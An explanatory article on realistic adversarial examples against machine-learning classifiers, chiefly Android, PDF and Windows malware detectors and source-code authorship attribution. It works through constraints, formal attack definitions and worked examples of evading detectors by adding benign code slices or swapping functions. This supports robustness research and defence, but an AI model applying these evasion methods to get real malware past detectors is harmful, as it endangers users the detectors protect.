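# Constraints on realistic adversarial examples in the problem space

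## Real objects, feature vectors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the colours of some pixels in a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, and the model labels an aeroplane as a dog. Attackers can target security software in the same way. Learned classifiers are used to decide whether an Android app or a PDF file is malicious and which programmer wrote a piece of source code, and in each case someone may want the classifier to get the answer wrong.

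A malware attacker has to deliver a file, while the model that checks it computes on a list of numbers extracted from the file. Researchers can often find a list that the model misclassifies, but the list itself cannot infect a computer. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), a study of image-based malware detection, notes that its own attacks on the numbers show how sensitive the model is but do not produce executable malware. Working files can also mislead deployed systems. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), changing just a few bytes of a file can mislead a neural network that identifies file types for Gmail, and the security of Gmail's malware classifier depends in part on that network.

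Such a file must meet five constraints to be a valid adversarial example: available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility, robustness to preprocessing, and no exploitation of a semantic gap. All five depend on the difference between a real object and the feature vector that a model computes on.

### From a program to a label

Quiring's doctoral thesis, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021), explains this difference with a short C function named foo, which computes the factorial of a number by calling itself.

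| Line | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int foo(int a){` | Opens a function that takes a whole number a |
| 2 | `int b;` | Declares a second whole number, b |
| 3 | `if (a < 2)` | Tests whether a is smaller than 2 |
| 4 | `return 1;` | If so, ends with the result 1 |
| 5 | `b = foo(a - 1);` | Otherwise calls the function again with a reduced by one |
| 6 | `return a * b;` | Ends with the product of a and b |
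| 7 | `}` | Closes the function |

Suppose a system has to name the author of this function. The function is one object z in the problem space Z, the set of all real objects the system may receive. Here Z contains every possible piece of source code; for a PDF scanner, it would contain every possible PDF file.

Many systems first preprocess the object. Quiring expands macros (abbreviations that a programmer defines at the top of a file) and runs a code formatter, so that the system cannot rely on indentation and bracket placement to identify the author. An image classifier typically shrinks each picture to a fixed size at this stage.

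The feature mapping φ turns the object z into a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space X. A simple mapping counts words. If the first five positions of the vector count "foo", "return", "typedef", "int" and "long", then the vector for foo starts with (2, 2, 0, 3, 0), and further positions count the other words. Practical attribution systems add features from the syntax tree, which places each construct of the program below the construct that contains it. The tree of foo has 21 pairs of neighbouring nodes, and the frequency of each kind of pair can be a feature.

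The classifier then computes one score per class. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes h_i(x) for the score of class i, which is higher the better x fits the class, and g(x) for the predicted label, which is the class with the highest score. If ρ is the preprocessing, the predicted label of a file z is g(φ(ρ(z))).

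### Evasion at test time

An evasion attack happens after training, when the model no longer changes. The attacker alters only the input. Suppose that the system gives foo a score of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for Carol, and so names Alice. An untargeted attack succeeds with any other name, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, the target class t. Pierazzi and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a quantity to minimise:

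f_t(x) = max_{i≠t} h_i(x) − h_t(x)

This is the best score among the other classes minus the score of the target. With Bob as the target, it starts at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and once it falls below zero, the system classifies the input as Bob. An attacker who wants a margin can require a value below −κ, for a κ they choose.

A feature-space attack works only with the numbers in the feature vector x. The attacker looks for a vector of changes δ, called a perturbation, that minimizes f_t(x + δ) while obeying a set of constraints Ω, for example that certain features can only increase. If the scores are differentiable functions of the features, as in a neural network, the attacker can compute the direction in which f_t falls fastest and follow it in small steps.

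A problem-space attack must produce an altered object z′ that the system misclassifies and that still works as intended. Every such object has a feature vector, so a successful attack implies that a misclassified vector exists. A complete search of the feature space could therefore rule out attacks by finding no such vector, but finding one does not prove that any real object produces it.

### Why a bound on the perturbation seemed enough

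Researchers first explored adversarial examples on images and normally worked in the feature space, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021). This was reasonable for images because, when the features are the pixels, φ changes nothing, and changing a pixel changes both the object and the vector. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and any such list of whole numbers between 0 and 255 is a picture, so a vector that fools the classifier can be saved directly as an image. Quiring shows a picture of an aeroplane at this size that a neural network labels as a dog, a truck or a car, depending on which of three slight perturbations is applied.

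To keep the altered picture similar to the original, researchers limited the size of δ, which they commonly measure in three ways. The L0 distance counts the features that differ, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature. None of them matches human perception perfectly, as Quiring notes, but a small enough value keeps the altered picture looking like the original. Since every vector within the pixel range is a valid image, this limit seemed to be the only constraint the attacker needed to meet.

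For programs, the same limit does not test whether a change preserves behaviour. Changing line 5 of foo so that the function calls itself with 1 − a instead of a − 1 leaves every word count the same, so all three distances are zero under the word-count mapping. But the function then returns a for any a of 2 or more, so an input of 3 gives 3 instead of the factorial, 6. Renaming foo to fact in both places in the original program lowers the count of foo by two and raises the count of fact by two, but the program still computes exactly what it did before.

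Limits of this kind are still common in malware research. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a robustness competition for Android malware detectors in which one track lets the attacker change up to 25, 50 or 100 entries of a binary vector with as many as 1,461,078 features. A separate track tests detectors against problem-space attacks and also caps modified features at 100. Pierazzi and colleagues consider such a cap less relevant once the attacker has to alter a real program. Most evasion research operates in the feature space, however, according to McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) in *REPLICANT*, an attack study on Android malware.

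### The inverse feature-mapping problem

To use a fooling vector x′ against a real system, an attacker has to find an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and its difficulty depends on whether φ is invertible and whether it is differentiable. If φ is invertible, as with raw pixels, the attacker can compute the object directly from the vector. If φ is differentiable but not invertible, as when a deep network computes internal features from an image, the attacker can still use derivatives to work out which pixels to change. For software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker must search for an edit to the program that brings its feature vector as close as possible to x′.

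Invertibility can fail in two ways. Several objects may share one vector, as the working and broken versions of foo do. Other vectors correspond to no object. Quiring gives the example of a vector with more opening than closing brackets, which no valid program can have.

In Android malware detection, a feature is 1 if an app contains some element, such as a permission or a call to a system function, and 0 if it doesn't. McFadden and colleagues point out that turning a 0 into a 1 requires adding the corresponding code, while turning a 1 into a 0 may require removing something the malware needs. Even when adding code, an attacker must still choose where and how to add it. Some detectors look for n-grams, which are short sequences of n consecutive items in a file. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) notes that an attacker can add the same n-gram in many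 ways, some of which produce a file that no longer runs or no longer follows the same program logic.

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, still name software as the standard example of a domain that, unlike images, has no clear inverse mapping.

### Four dilemmas in one short function

Mapping objects to feature vectors causes difficulties, as does the inverse mapping. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) described a "problem-feature space dilemma" with two directions. Quiring later divided it into four dilemmas, three in mapping objects to vectors and one in mapping vectors back to objects.

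First, the attacker can make only some changes. Suppose a feature vector that fools the model requires one fewer "return" in foo. Deleting line 4 achieves this, and the result is still syntactically valid C. But the condition in line 3 now governs line 5, so calling foo with 1 leads to calls with 0, −1, −2 and so on, and nothing stops the recursion. The language also rules out some feature values entirely. In C++, a function call must be inside a function, so a feature that measures the call's depth in the syntax tree can never equal 1.

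Secondly, a single edit tends to change several features. Some edits require others. If the attacker renames foo in line 1, they must also rename it in line 5, or the program will call a function that does not exist. Features also overlap, because the mapping derives many of them from the same code. If the attacker merges the declaration of b in line 2 with the assignment in line 5, the count of "b" drops from three to two and part of the syntax tree changes. Many systems also normalise the counts, weighting each by how common the word is across the training programs and then rescaling, so altering one count can shift the others.

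Quiring measures this with another small program, a loop that prints the numbers from 0 to 9. The attacker wants to remove one syntactic pattern, a variable declaration in the loop head, so they move the declaration to the line above. Even this small edit changes 17 of the program's 289 features, and normalisation would have changed more. The changes the attacker did not intend are the side-effect features.

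The third dilemma is that the same transformation can have different effects in different places. The thesis mentions files with several loops, where rewriting one loop affects different features than rewriting the next because the neighbouring code differs. Foo has no loop, but it has two return statements. Putting curly brackets around the return in line 4 adds a node to the tree between the condition and the return. Putting them around the return in line 6 adds a node directly under the function body and pushes the multiplication one level down. An attacker who has measured the effect of an edit in one place therefore cannot assume the effect will be the same elsewhere.

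The fourth is the inverse problem again. Many programs share the word counts of foo, so nobody can tell from the counts alone which program is meant or whether it computes a factorial. Vector arithmetic makes the problem worse. An attacker can easily subtract one program's vector from another's, but has no way to construct a program that corresponds to the difference, and one may not exist.

The same problems arise outside source code. In a PDF file, an attacker cannot change the contents freely, and features depend on one another. In ordinary text, replacing one word may require changing the rest of the sentence to keep it grammatical. Quiring concludes that most security domains face these dilemmas and that images are an exception.

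### Missing the vector and still evading the detector

The dilemmas do not by themselves keep a system safe, because an attack can succeed with an imperfect inverse. A classifier assigns the same label to a whole region of the feature space, so the attacker's object only has to land somewhere in the right region, not exactly on x′. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, notes that Šrndić and Laskov mapped perturbations back to files with an approximate inverse. The resulting files did not have the intended vectors but could still evade malware scanners. In *PAD*'s preliminary experiments on Android features, side-effect features did not notably weaken the attack either. Those experiments used one refined version of a single feature set, so they are weak evidence about detectors with other features.

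Attacks usually avoid this problem by starting from the object. Quiring describes an attacker who edits the program, then uses the new feature vector and scores computed by the system to choose the next edit. Because the attacker searches among real files, the attack never needs an exact inverse of the feature mapping. It still needs a rule for which edits are allowed, which a limit on the length of δ cannot provide.

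## The five constraints and the search problem they define

The five constraints together provide that rule. The table gives each one with an example and adds the status that Quiring assigns to it.

| Constraint | Requirement | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker makes only edits that the format and the attacker's tools allow. | A C++ program can use a different data type, but it cannot contain a misspelled keyword. | Mandatory |
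| Preserved semantics | The altered object behaves as the original does. | Malware keeps its malicious function after the edit. | Mandatory |
| Plausibility | The altered object does not look manipulated to whoever may inspect it. | Rewritten source code still reads as if a person had written it. | Mandatory |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The attack still works after automatic clean-up of the object. | An attack on code attribution does not rely on indentation, which a code formatter resets. | Recommended |
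| No exploitation of a semantic gap | The attack does not depend on a difference between what the model's pipeline reads and what the application reads. | An attack on a PDF scanner does not hide its changes in a part of the file that PDF readers skip. | Recommended |

### How the list grew

The list of constraints started with Quiring, Maier and Rieck's 2019 attack on code attribution. They allowed only rewrites designed to keep the program's behaviour, did not change the layout because anyone can normalise it, and surveyed developers on whether the results looked natural.

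Pierazzi and colleagues then generalised these requirements to any kind of object and defined four constraints: available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. Earlier papers had mentioned these constraints, but never as a set. A fixed list lets researchers compare attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks on images, audio, text, PDF files and programs, and found that three did not explicitly consider preprocessing. One attack, which appends bytes to Windows programs, did not explicitly consider plausibility.

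They invited other researchers to add constraints, and Quiring added the one on semantic gaps. Quiring's thesis separates mandatory constraints from optional ones, which it recommends for "advanced adversarial examples". The optional ones are robustness to preprocessing and the absence of a semantic gap. An attack that violates them can still expose a severe weakness, and real attackers are likely to try the easiest route first. But a defender who improves the system will probably close that route, so an attack that doesn't rely on it is stronger.

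The formal definition in the same thesis drops this distinction and requires an attack to satisfy all five constraints. Two evaluators can therefore both follow Quiring and still disagree about whether a file is valid, so they need to state which constraints they enforced.

The list changed again in the abstract of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, where Cortellazzi and colleagues replace the original abstract's robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" and keep the other three names. The new abstract does not define the term, but the original paper criticises an earlier malware attack for leaving artifacts that simple checks can detect without machine learning. If the word keeps that meaning, the constraint now concerns the traces an edit leaves in the file, whether or not a clean-up step would remove them. The new abstract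 does not list semantic gaps separately, although Quiring is a co-author.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Pierazzi and colleagues define a problem-space attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the transformation sequence T that solves:

minimise f_t(φ(T(z))) over all T ∈ 𝒯

subject to:

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every τ ∈ Υ

π(T(z)) = 1 for every π ∈ Π

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A ∈ Λ

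The first line is the attacker's objective. T is a sequence T_n ∘ … ∘ T_1, in which the attacker applies T_1 first and T_n last, and 𝒯 is the set of available sequences. T(z) is the altered object z′. The functions φ and f_t are as before, so the attack succeeds only if the minimum is below zero. The problem can therefore have a solution that fails to fool the classifier.

The second line requires preserved semantics. Υ is a suite of automated tests, τ is one of them, and ⟦z⟧^τ is the behaviour of z during that test. The broken version of foo, which calls itself with 1 − a, still returns the correct results for the inputs 1 and 2, so it would pass a suite that contains only those inputs. The formula therefore guarantees the same behaviour only where the tests check it.

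Π is a set of plausibility tests, which people usually carry out. Each test π returns 1 if the object passes and 0 otherwise. A semantic test compares the altered object with the original, while a plausibility test involves only the altered object, like an inspection by an analyst who has never seen the original.

Λ is the set of preprocessing operators that the attack should withstand, and each operator A in Λ, such as a code formatter, must leave the entire object unchanged. Renaming foo to fact satisfies this condition only if the attacker also delivers the file already formatted. The model receives φ(ρ(T(z))), where ρ is the system's actual preprocessing. If ρ belongs to Λ, then ρ(T(z)) = T(z), so the objective can omit ρ and still give the same vector. Quiring's objective keeps ρ, so it stays correct even if the preprocessing changes the file.

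None of the conditions limits the size of δ. Quiring notes that a distance limit is unnecessary as long as the attack satisfies all the constraints. For an attacker who still wants to change as little as possible, Quiring gives a second version of the problem, which minimises the number of transformations in the sequence and makes the target label a condition. The count is a rough measure, since one transformation may rename a variable while another replaces a data type throughout the program. Alternatives include the edit distance between two texts and similarity measures for trees and graphs.

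### A formula for the fifth constraint

Quiring gives no separate formula for the constraint on semantic gaps, but describes it in words: the adversarial example "remains intact if semantic gaps are mitigated or closed". This can take the same form as the other conditions. Let Ψ be a set of repaired versions of the system, each with one or more gaps closed. A repaired version has its own feature mapping φ′ and, if the defender retrains the model, its own attack objective f′_t. The condition is then:

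f′_t(φ′(T(z))) < 0 for every (φ′, f′_t) ∈ Ψ

Every repaired version of the system must still misclassify the file. Quiring describes PDF attacks that inject content between the file's reference table and its trailer. PDF readers ignore this content, but the feature extraction includes it. A repaired mapping φ′ would skip it, so φ′(T(z)) = φ′(z) and the altered file would get the same score as the original. If the repaired system recognises the original as malicious, the attack fails the condition.

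Some gaps would also fit the simpler condition A(T(z)) = T(z). For instance, an operator could cut off bytes after the real end of a Windows program. But Quiring points out that preprocessing cannot close every gap. If the feature mapping φ skips the part of a file that contains the malicious code, cleaning the file will not make the model read it. The defender has to change φ, which is why the formula above uses repaired systems and not just repaired files.

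This condition also depends on a classifier, unlike the other three. It can only cover repairs that someone has thought of, so an attack that exploits an unknown gap would pass.

### From constraints on files to constraints on vectors

Pierazzi and colleagues combine their four constraints into a set Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ} and write T(z) ⊨ Γ if a sequence satisfies all of them. Quiring's Γ also includes the fifth constraint. The feature-space constraints Ω follow from Γ. For example, if the attacker can only add code to an app, a binary feature can change from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0.

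Other constraints have no equivalent in the feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of requiring a program's size to be similar to that of benign programs, which a rule on vectors may be unable to enforce. Similarly, no rule about δ can accept the working version of foo and reject the broken one, because both have the same word counts.

Ω is therefore the weaker set. Every valid file produces a change that Ω permits, but Ω also permits changes that no valid file produces. Pierazzi and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which Ω permits one large region of the feature space and Γ permits only two separate areas inside it. The attacker follows the gradient to the best vector that Ω permits, x + δ*, and lands outside both areas. To get a real object, the attacker has to move back into one of them, which adds the side-effect features η:

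φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack, but they cannot improve on the best value that Ω permits. For example, if f_t is −0.4 at x + δ*, no valid file can score below −0.4. The best valid file might score −0.1 and still fool the classifier, or it might score 0.2 and fail. If the attacker instead stops as soon as the vector crosses the decision boundary, η can push the vector back across the boundary or further into the target class.

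### Theorem 1: no file without a vector

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω, meaning that some δ* satisfies Ω and gives f_t(x + δ*) < 0.

They prove this by contradiction. Assume that no permitted vector fools the classifier but that some valid sequence T of k transformations does. If the i-th transformation changes the feature vector by δ_i, the total change is δ† = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_k, and f_t(x + δ†) is below zero because the attack succeeds. Since Γ is at least as strict as Ω, δ† must satisfy Ω. So δ† is a permitted vector that fools the classifier, which contradicts the assumption.

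The theorem allows a complete search of the feature space to rule out attacks, but it depends entirely on the step from Γ to Ω. If a handwritten Ω is too strict, a valid file can produce a change that Ω forbids.

A hypothetical malware detector has three binary features. A suspicious function call adds 2 to an app's score, a certain permission adds 1, and a common harmless library subtracts 0.5. The detector then subtracts 1 and flags the app if the result is above zero. A malicious app with the call and the permission scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. If Ω permits only additions, the attacker can lower the score only to 1.5, by adding the library. The detector still flags the app, so the evaluator concludes that the app cannot evade it.

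But suppose the attacker can replace the suspicious call with a different function that does the same job. The result is then 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the app evades the detector. Theorem 1 remains true, but the evaluator cannot use it here, because this Ω does not follow from what the attacker can do. Such replacements are realistic, since the source-code transformations Quiring describes include replacing one output function with another.

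A limit on the number of changed features causes the same problem unless it follows from a constraint on the files. The highest limit in the competition described in *DeepTrust* was 100 features, but a detector that withstands every change within that limit may still fail against a working app with 101 changed features.

If Ω is too loose, Theorem 1 still applies but is less useful, because some vector will almost always fool the classifier and finding it reveals little about real files. A useful Ω allows every vector that a valid file can produce and as few others as possible. Researchers have tried both writing such constraints and learning them from data.

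### Theorem 2: when a vector is enough

The second theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that a fooling vector exists under Ω, and also that:

for every δ ⊨ Ω, there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

Then a problem-space attack exists. This follows directly, because δ* is one of the permitted changes and so some valid sequence must produce it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They assume that the attacker can change any single feature by any amount without affecting the others, so the attacker only has to work through the nonzero entries of δ* one at a time. This assumption is stronger than the condition, though they present it as a restatement. Suppose that two features count opening and closing brackets. Ω would permit only changes that keep the two counts equal. Valid edits might produce all of these changes, even though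 no valid edit changes one count alone.

Even the original condition requires far more than an attack needs, because a single valid file with f_t below zero is enough, whether or not other vectors correspond to files. Pierazzi and colleagues require every permitted vector to correspond to a file because the attacker may not know which sequence of transformations leads to a particular vector. Their condition describes an ideal situation for the attacker, who can choose any vector in the feature space and be certain of turning it into a file.

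Images come close to this, since an attacker can set each pixel independently, but the result still depends on Λ. If Λ includes lossy compression, which alters most pixel patterns, most pictures fail the condition A(T(z)) = T(z), and many permitted vectors no longer correspond to a valid image.

For software, the condition usually fails because edits have side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks and list nonzero side effects for three, one on JavaScript and two on Android apps. They list side effects close to zero for another three, on source code, PDF files and Windows programs, and none for the remaining five. Four of those five are attacks on images, faces, audio and text.

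The fifth is the attack that appends bytes to Windows programs. The program never uses these bytes, so the attacker can choose them freely without causing side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues cover such cases with a corollary, which states that if the condition holds for only some of the features, the attacker can restrict the search to those. For appended bytes, this freedom comes from a semantic gap, which Quiring notes a defender can mitigate by finding the real end of the file. An attack that also meets the fifth constraint would have to give up these features, and would then lose the easy way to turn a feature vector into a file.

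### Searching for a valid sequence

Without that easy route, the attacker has to search for a sequence. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish problem-driven searches, where the attacker edits objects and observes how the classifier responds, from gradient-driven searches, where the attacker uses the gradient in the feature space to choose edits. Quiring renames the second group "feature-driven" and divides it further, since an attacker can also aim for a target vector without computing a gradient. For example, the attacker can take the vector of an existing object in the target class and edit the malicious object until its vector is close to that one.

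Xu, Qi and Evans's attack on PDF malware classifiers is problem-driven. It makes random changes to a malicious PDF, discards the versions that fail a functionality test, keeps those with the lowest malware scores and repeats. A feature-driven attack on text computes the direction in which the classifier's score changes most for a given word, then looks for the dictionary word whose vector is closest to that direction.

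A problem-driven search needs only the classifier's output, so it also works when the attacker does not know the model or cannot compute a gradient. It accounts for side effects automatically because every score comes from a real object. But it can get stuck when single edits do not change the score, which often happens with random forests. These combine many decision trees and give the same score to whole regions of the feature space. Quiring therefore uses a search that tries several edits in a row before choosing the next one.

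The search also determines how the attacker meets the constraints. Random changes break many files, so the attacker has to test every candidate. An attacker who uses only edits designed to preserve behaviour needs fewer tests but has fewer files to choose from.

### A valid variant need not exist

A search can also fail because no variant of the malware evades the detector. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, makes this point while arguing for training malware detectors on synthetic feature vectors, which are easier to produce than working malware variants. For a malware sample m and a detector D, Rullo defines V(m) as the set of variants that keep the malware's functionality, and E(m, D) as the set of those variants that D labels benign. Because every variant has to keep working, V(m) is discrete and highly constrained, so D may recognise every variant as malware. E(m, D) is then empty, and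 no attack on that sample can succeed.

Rullo considers only the constraint of preserved functionality. The other constraints can only remove variants from the set, so they make it more likely that no valid adversarial example exists. But the argument shows only that this can happen, and even an impractical detector that flags every file would be enough to prove that.

The Android experiments of Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that the empty case may be rare for some practical detectors. They attacked a standard detector and a version hardened against evasion, starting from malicious apps that each had caught (5,330 for the standard detector and 4,108 for the hardened one). After excluding the apps that crashed their editing tool, they produced a variant of every remaining app that evaded the detector. They considered the variants valid mainly because of how they were built, so the result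 depends on that construction meeting the constraints.

Rullo also argues that no fixed number of search steps is enough to find an evading variant for every combination of malware, detector and attack, even when one exists. A failed search therefore does not prove that a file has no evading variant.

An evaluator can use Theorem 1 to prove that a file has no valid adversarial version if Ω permits every change that a valid file can produce and the minimum of f_t under Ω is not below zero. For the three-feature detector above, this minimum is easy to calculate because each feature contributes separately, so the evaluator can set each one to the value that helps the attacker most. For a deep neural network, a gradient search may miss the minimum, so its failure to find a fooling vector does not prove that none exists.

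## Available transformations and their side effects

An attacker can add something to an object, remove something from it, or modify it, which Pierazzi and colleagues treat as a removal combined with an addition. The object's format determines which changes are possible. In ordinary text, an attacker can misspell a word or replace a letter with a lookalike character, and readers will usually still understand the message. Programs break far more easily when changed, and many attacks on them only add content.

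### Why many attacks on software only add

Adding content is the easiest way to modify a program without breaking it, because new code that never runs cannot change what the program does. Quiring points out that to remove or rewrite code safely, an attacker has to understand what it means and how the program uses it. Pierazzi and colleagues restricted their Android attack to additions for this reason.

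Additions can still change an app's behaviour. Every Android app has a manifest, a file that lists the app's parts and the permissions it requests. A manifest entry called an intent filter can, for example, register the app as a program for opening PDF files. Android would then offer the app whenever the user opened a PDF, and if the user chose the app, the added code could run. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore never add intent filters.

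An attacker who can only add is also limited in how far they can lower a malware score. Suppose that a detector uses binary features and a linear score:

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The weight wᵢ is the amount that feature i adds to the score when it is present, and b is a constant. A positive score means malware, so the attacker wants h to fall below zero. They can only switch on absent features, and only those with negative weights help, so the lowest score they can reach is:

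h(x) + Σ wᵢ, summed over every i with xᵢ = 0 and wᵢ < 0

If this value is above zero, no combination of additions evades the detector. A defender can guarantee this for every detected app by using a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature never lowers the score. For a linear score, this means no weight is negative, so the sum is empty.

Pierazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Incer and colleagues, in which monotonic classifiers for Windows malware produced many false positives and lowered the detection rate by 13% on average. These classifiers also require someone to select features by hand that attackers find hard to change. Attackers might get around the defence by adding a small amount of malicious code to a benign app, which starts with a low score. Pierazzi and colleagues did not test this because it would require a dataset with the malicious lines of each app marked.

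Removing or modifying code gives the attacker more options than adding code, because it can switch off suspicious features. In the three-feature detector described earlier, additions could lower the score only to 1.5, while replacing the suspicious call made evasion possible. Obfuscation, which rewrites code to make its purpose harder to recognise, can also hide a call or a web address from the feature extraction. But a rewrite can break the program if another part still refers to the old version, and antivirus companies often flag files simply because they are obfuscated.

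Quiring notes that adding a large amount of unused content makes an object less plausible, and preprocessing may remove it. Replacing content with an equivalent, such as a synonym in a text, may raise no further suspicion. The safest change for the program's behaviour is therefore not always the best for the other constraints.

### Whole slices or single items

Attackers who add code must also decide how much to add at once. In code transplantation, they copy a slice of one app, the donor, into another app, the host, along with everything the slice depends on. Software engineers developed the technique to move functions between programs automatically. Yang and colleagues (2017) used it to move components between malicious Android apps, and later attacks copied code from benign apps into malware. A transplanted slice is working code, so it looks more natural than an isolated function call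 whose result the program never uses.

A fine-grained attack instead adds or changes single items, such as one function call, one permission or one string. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, compares the two approaches using the example of adding a web address to an app. With transplantation, the attacker has to copy the entire class that contains the address. That class also contains a function call unrelated to the attack, and the transplantation tool adds a placeholder for an Android telephony class because the copied code refers to it. A detector may count both the call and the placeholder as features.

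ADE, an older fine-grained tool, adds only the address but puts it in a register (a storage slot for a value) that cannot hold text. The resulting app has no extra features but is broken.

Scano and colleagues also rate ten earlier attacks. The table summarises their ratings for three groups.

| Approach | Side effects | Expected effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation of whole modules | Medium to high | Medium | The altered app often fails to build |
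| Fine changes to a few kinds of item | Low | Low | Detectors that use other features are hardly affected |
| Fine changes to many kinds of item, including obfuscation | Low | High | Faulty rewrites break the app |

These ratings are qualitative and come from researchers proposing a competing attack, but the reasoning behind the effectiveness column is sound. If an attacker can add only function calls, a detector that relies mostly on permissions will give the altered app almost the same score. Transplantation affects many kinds of features, but the attacker cannot choose them individually. The last row describes ADE, whose approach Scano and colleagues tried to make reliable. Their tool also adds and obfuscates single items, but it first discards every manipulation that causes a build to fail or has little effect on the target model.

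### Where the altered object lands

The extra features in the transplantation example are side-effect features (η), which arise because the altered object has to stay valid. If an attacker adds a function call, for example, the call needs valid parameters and the program has to import the code that defines it. An attacker who merges two programs may also have to rename parts that share a name. Any of these steps can change the feature vector.

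Pierazzi and colleagues compare the shift from x + δ to x + δ + η to projection in numerical optimisation, where an optimiser that reaches a forbidden point can move back to the permitted region, typically to the nearest point in it. The comparison is only partial, because the attacker has no formula for the set of vectors that valid files produce and so cannot calculate the nearest one. They have to edit the file, or estimate the effect of the edit, to find out which vector results.

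With a linear score, the effect of η is easy to calculate, because each part of the change contributes separately:

h(x + δ + η) = h(x) + w·δ + w·η

Here w·δ is the sum of all intended feature changes, each multiplied by its weight, and w·η is the same sum for the side effects.

Consider a hypothetical malicious app with a score of +1.2. The attacker plans to add a screen from a benign app and a common web address, which together contribute −1.7 and should lower the score to −0.5, enough to evade the detector. However, the code for the screen also reads the phone's identification number and needs an extra permission. These side effects add 0.6, so the actual score is +0.1 and the detector still classifies the app as malware.

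The attacker then adds another harmless feature that contributes −0.5 to the score. This feature needs no supporting code, so adding it has no side effects. The score falls from 0.1 to −0.4, and the app evades the detector.

The same edits could have worked immediately on a different app. If the malware already read the identification number and had the permission, both features would already be 1, so adding them again would have no effect and the score would be −0.5, as planned. The side effects of a slice of code depend on the host app, so an attacker cannot assign the slice a fixed η.

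A safety margin can help. If the attacker had kept adding features until the planned score was below −0.6, side effects worth +0.6 would not have pushed the app back over the boundary. But a larger margin requires a larger change to the file, and it gives no guarantee because each additional slice can have its own side effects. The calculation is also harder for a deep neural network, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the attacker cannot just add up the contributions of δ and η.

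### How the search deals with side effects

Unlike a gradient-driven search, a problem-driven search scores only real files, so every score already includes the side effects. In the example above, the attacker would see +0.1 instead of the planned −0.5 and keep searching, without needing to know which features changed.

This takes the attacker time and queries, because every candidate has to be a real file and go through the classifier. The attacker also has to decide how many candidates to keep. Hill climbing improves one file at a time and may find a solution quickly, but it gets stuck more easily at a point where every small edit makes the score worse. Genetic programming, which Xu, Qi and Evans used in their attack on PDF classifiers, improves a population of files at once and can follow several promising directions.

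In a gradient-driven search, the attacker chooses features before editing the file. For a linear score, the gradient is simply the list of weights, so the most useful feature to add is the absent one with the most negative weight. But this calculation leaves out η, and the attacker has to correct for it. Quiring describes three ways to do so:

- **Correct after each edit.** The attacker calculates the gradient, makes one edit, extracts the features of the real file and starts the next calculation from there. Errors do not build up, but the attacker has to create a file at every step.
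- **Make all the edits at once.** Šrndić and Laskov used this method in an attack that imitates existing benign PDF files. The dependencies between features then have to be considered only once, but the result is less predictable, so they repeated the attack with several target vectors.
- **Measure the side effects in advance.** The attacker tries each edit on a very simple test object and records which features change. The real host may react differently, but the attacker can rank the edits by their approximate total effect.

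In the example, if the attacker had measured side effects in advance, they would have known that the benign screen brings features worth +0.6. They could then have looked for another screen with fewer side effects or planned the additional change from the start.

If the attacker cannot inspect the model, or the model has no usable gradient, they can train a substitute model and run a gradient-driven search on that. Šrndić and Laskov did this for a random forest. The resulting file may not fool the original classifier, even if the attacker has measured every side effect correctly. More recently, Scano and colleagues developed an encoding that represents the side effects of each manipulation and lets gradient descent choose among the manipulations directly.

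### The Android transplantation experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested a gradient-driven transplantation attack on 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They labeled the apps using reports from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners. They considered an app benign if no scanner flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest.

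They trained two classifiers on a random 66% of the apps and used the rest for testing. DREBIN, a detector from 2014, records whether an app contains certain permissions, web addresses, components and other items. It adds up their weights with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns a linear boundary between two classes. Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN that Demontis and colleagues hardened against evasion by spreading the weights more evenly. If each weight is capped at 0.25, for instance, an attacker has to change at least five binary features to bring a score of 1.2 below zero, while one might be enough without a cap.

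The hardening also made Sec-SVM worse at detecting unaltered malware in this test. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught about 90% and Sec-SVM about 69%. For each classifier, Pierazzi and colleagues altered only the apps it had caught, since the others already evaded it.

They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier, including its training data and weights, and that the defender examined the app's code without running it. The attack had two phases.

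In the preparation phase, they selected the 500 features that lowered the malware score most and collected up to five slices of benign code for each. A slice contained the place where the feature occurred, the functions reachable from there and the statements needed to supply its parameters. For a feature representing a screen, the slice contained the command that opens the screen, the screen's code and the statements that prepare the command.

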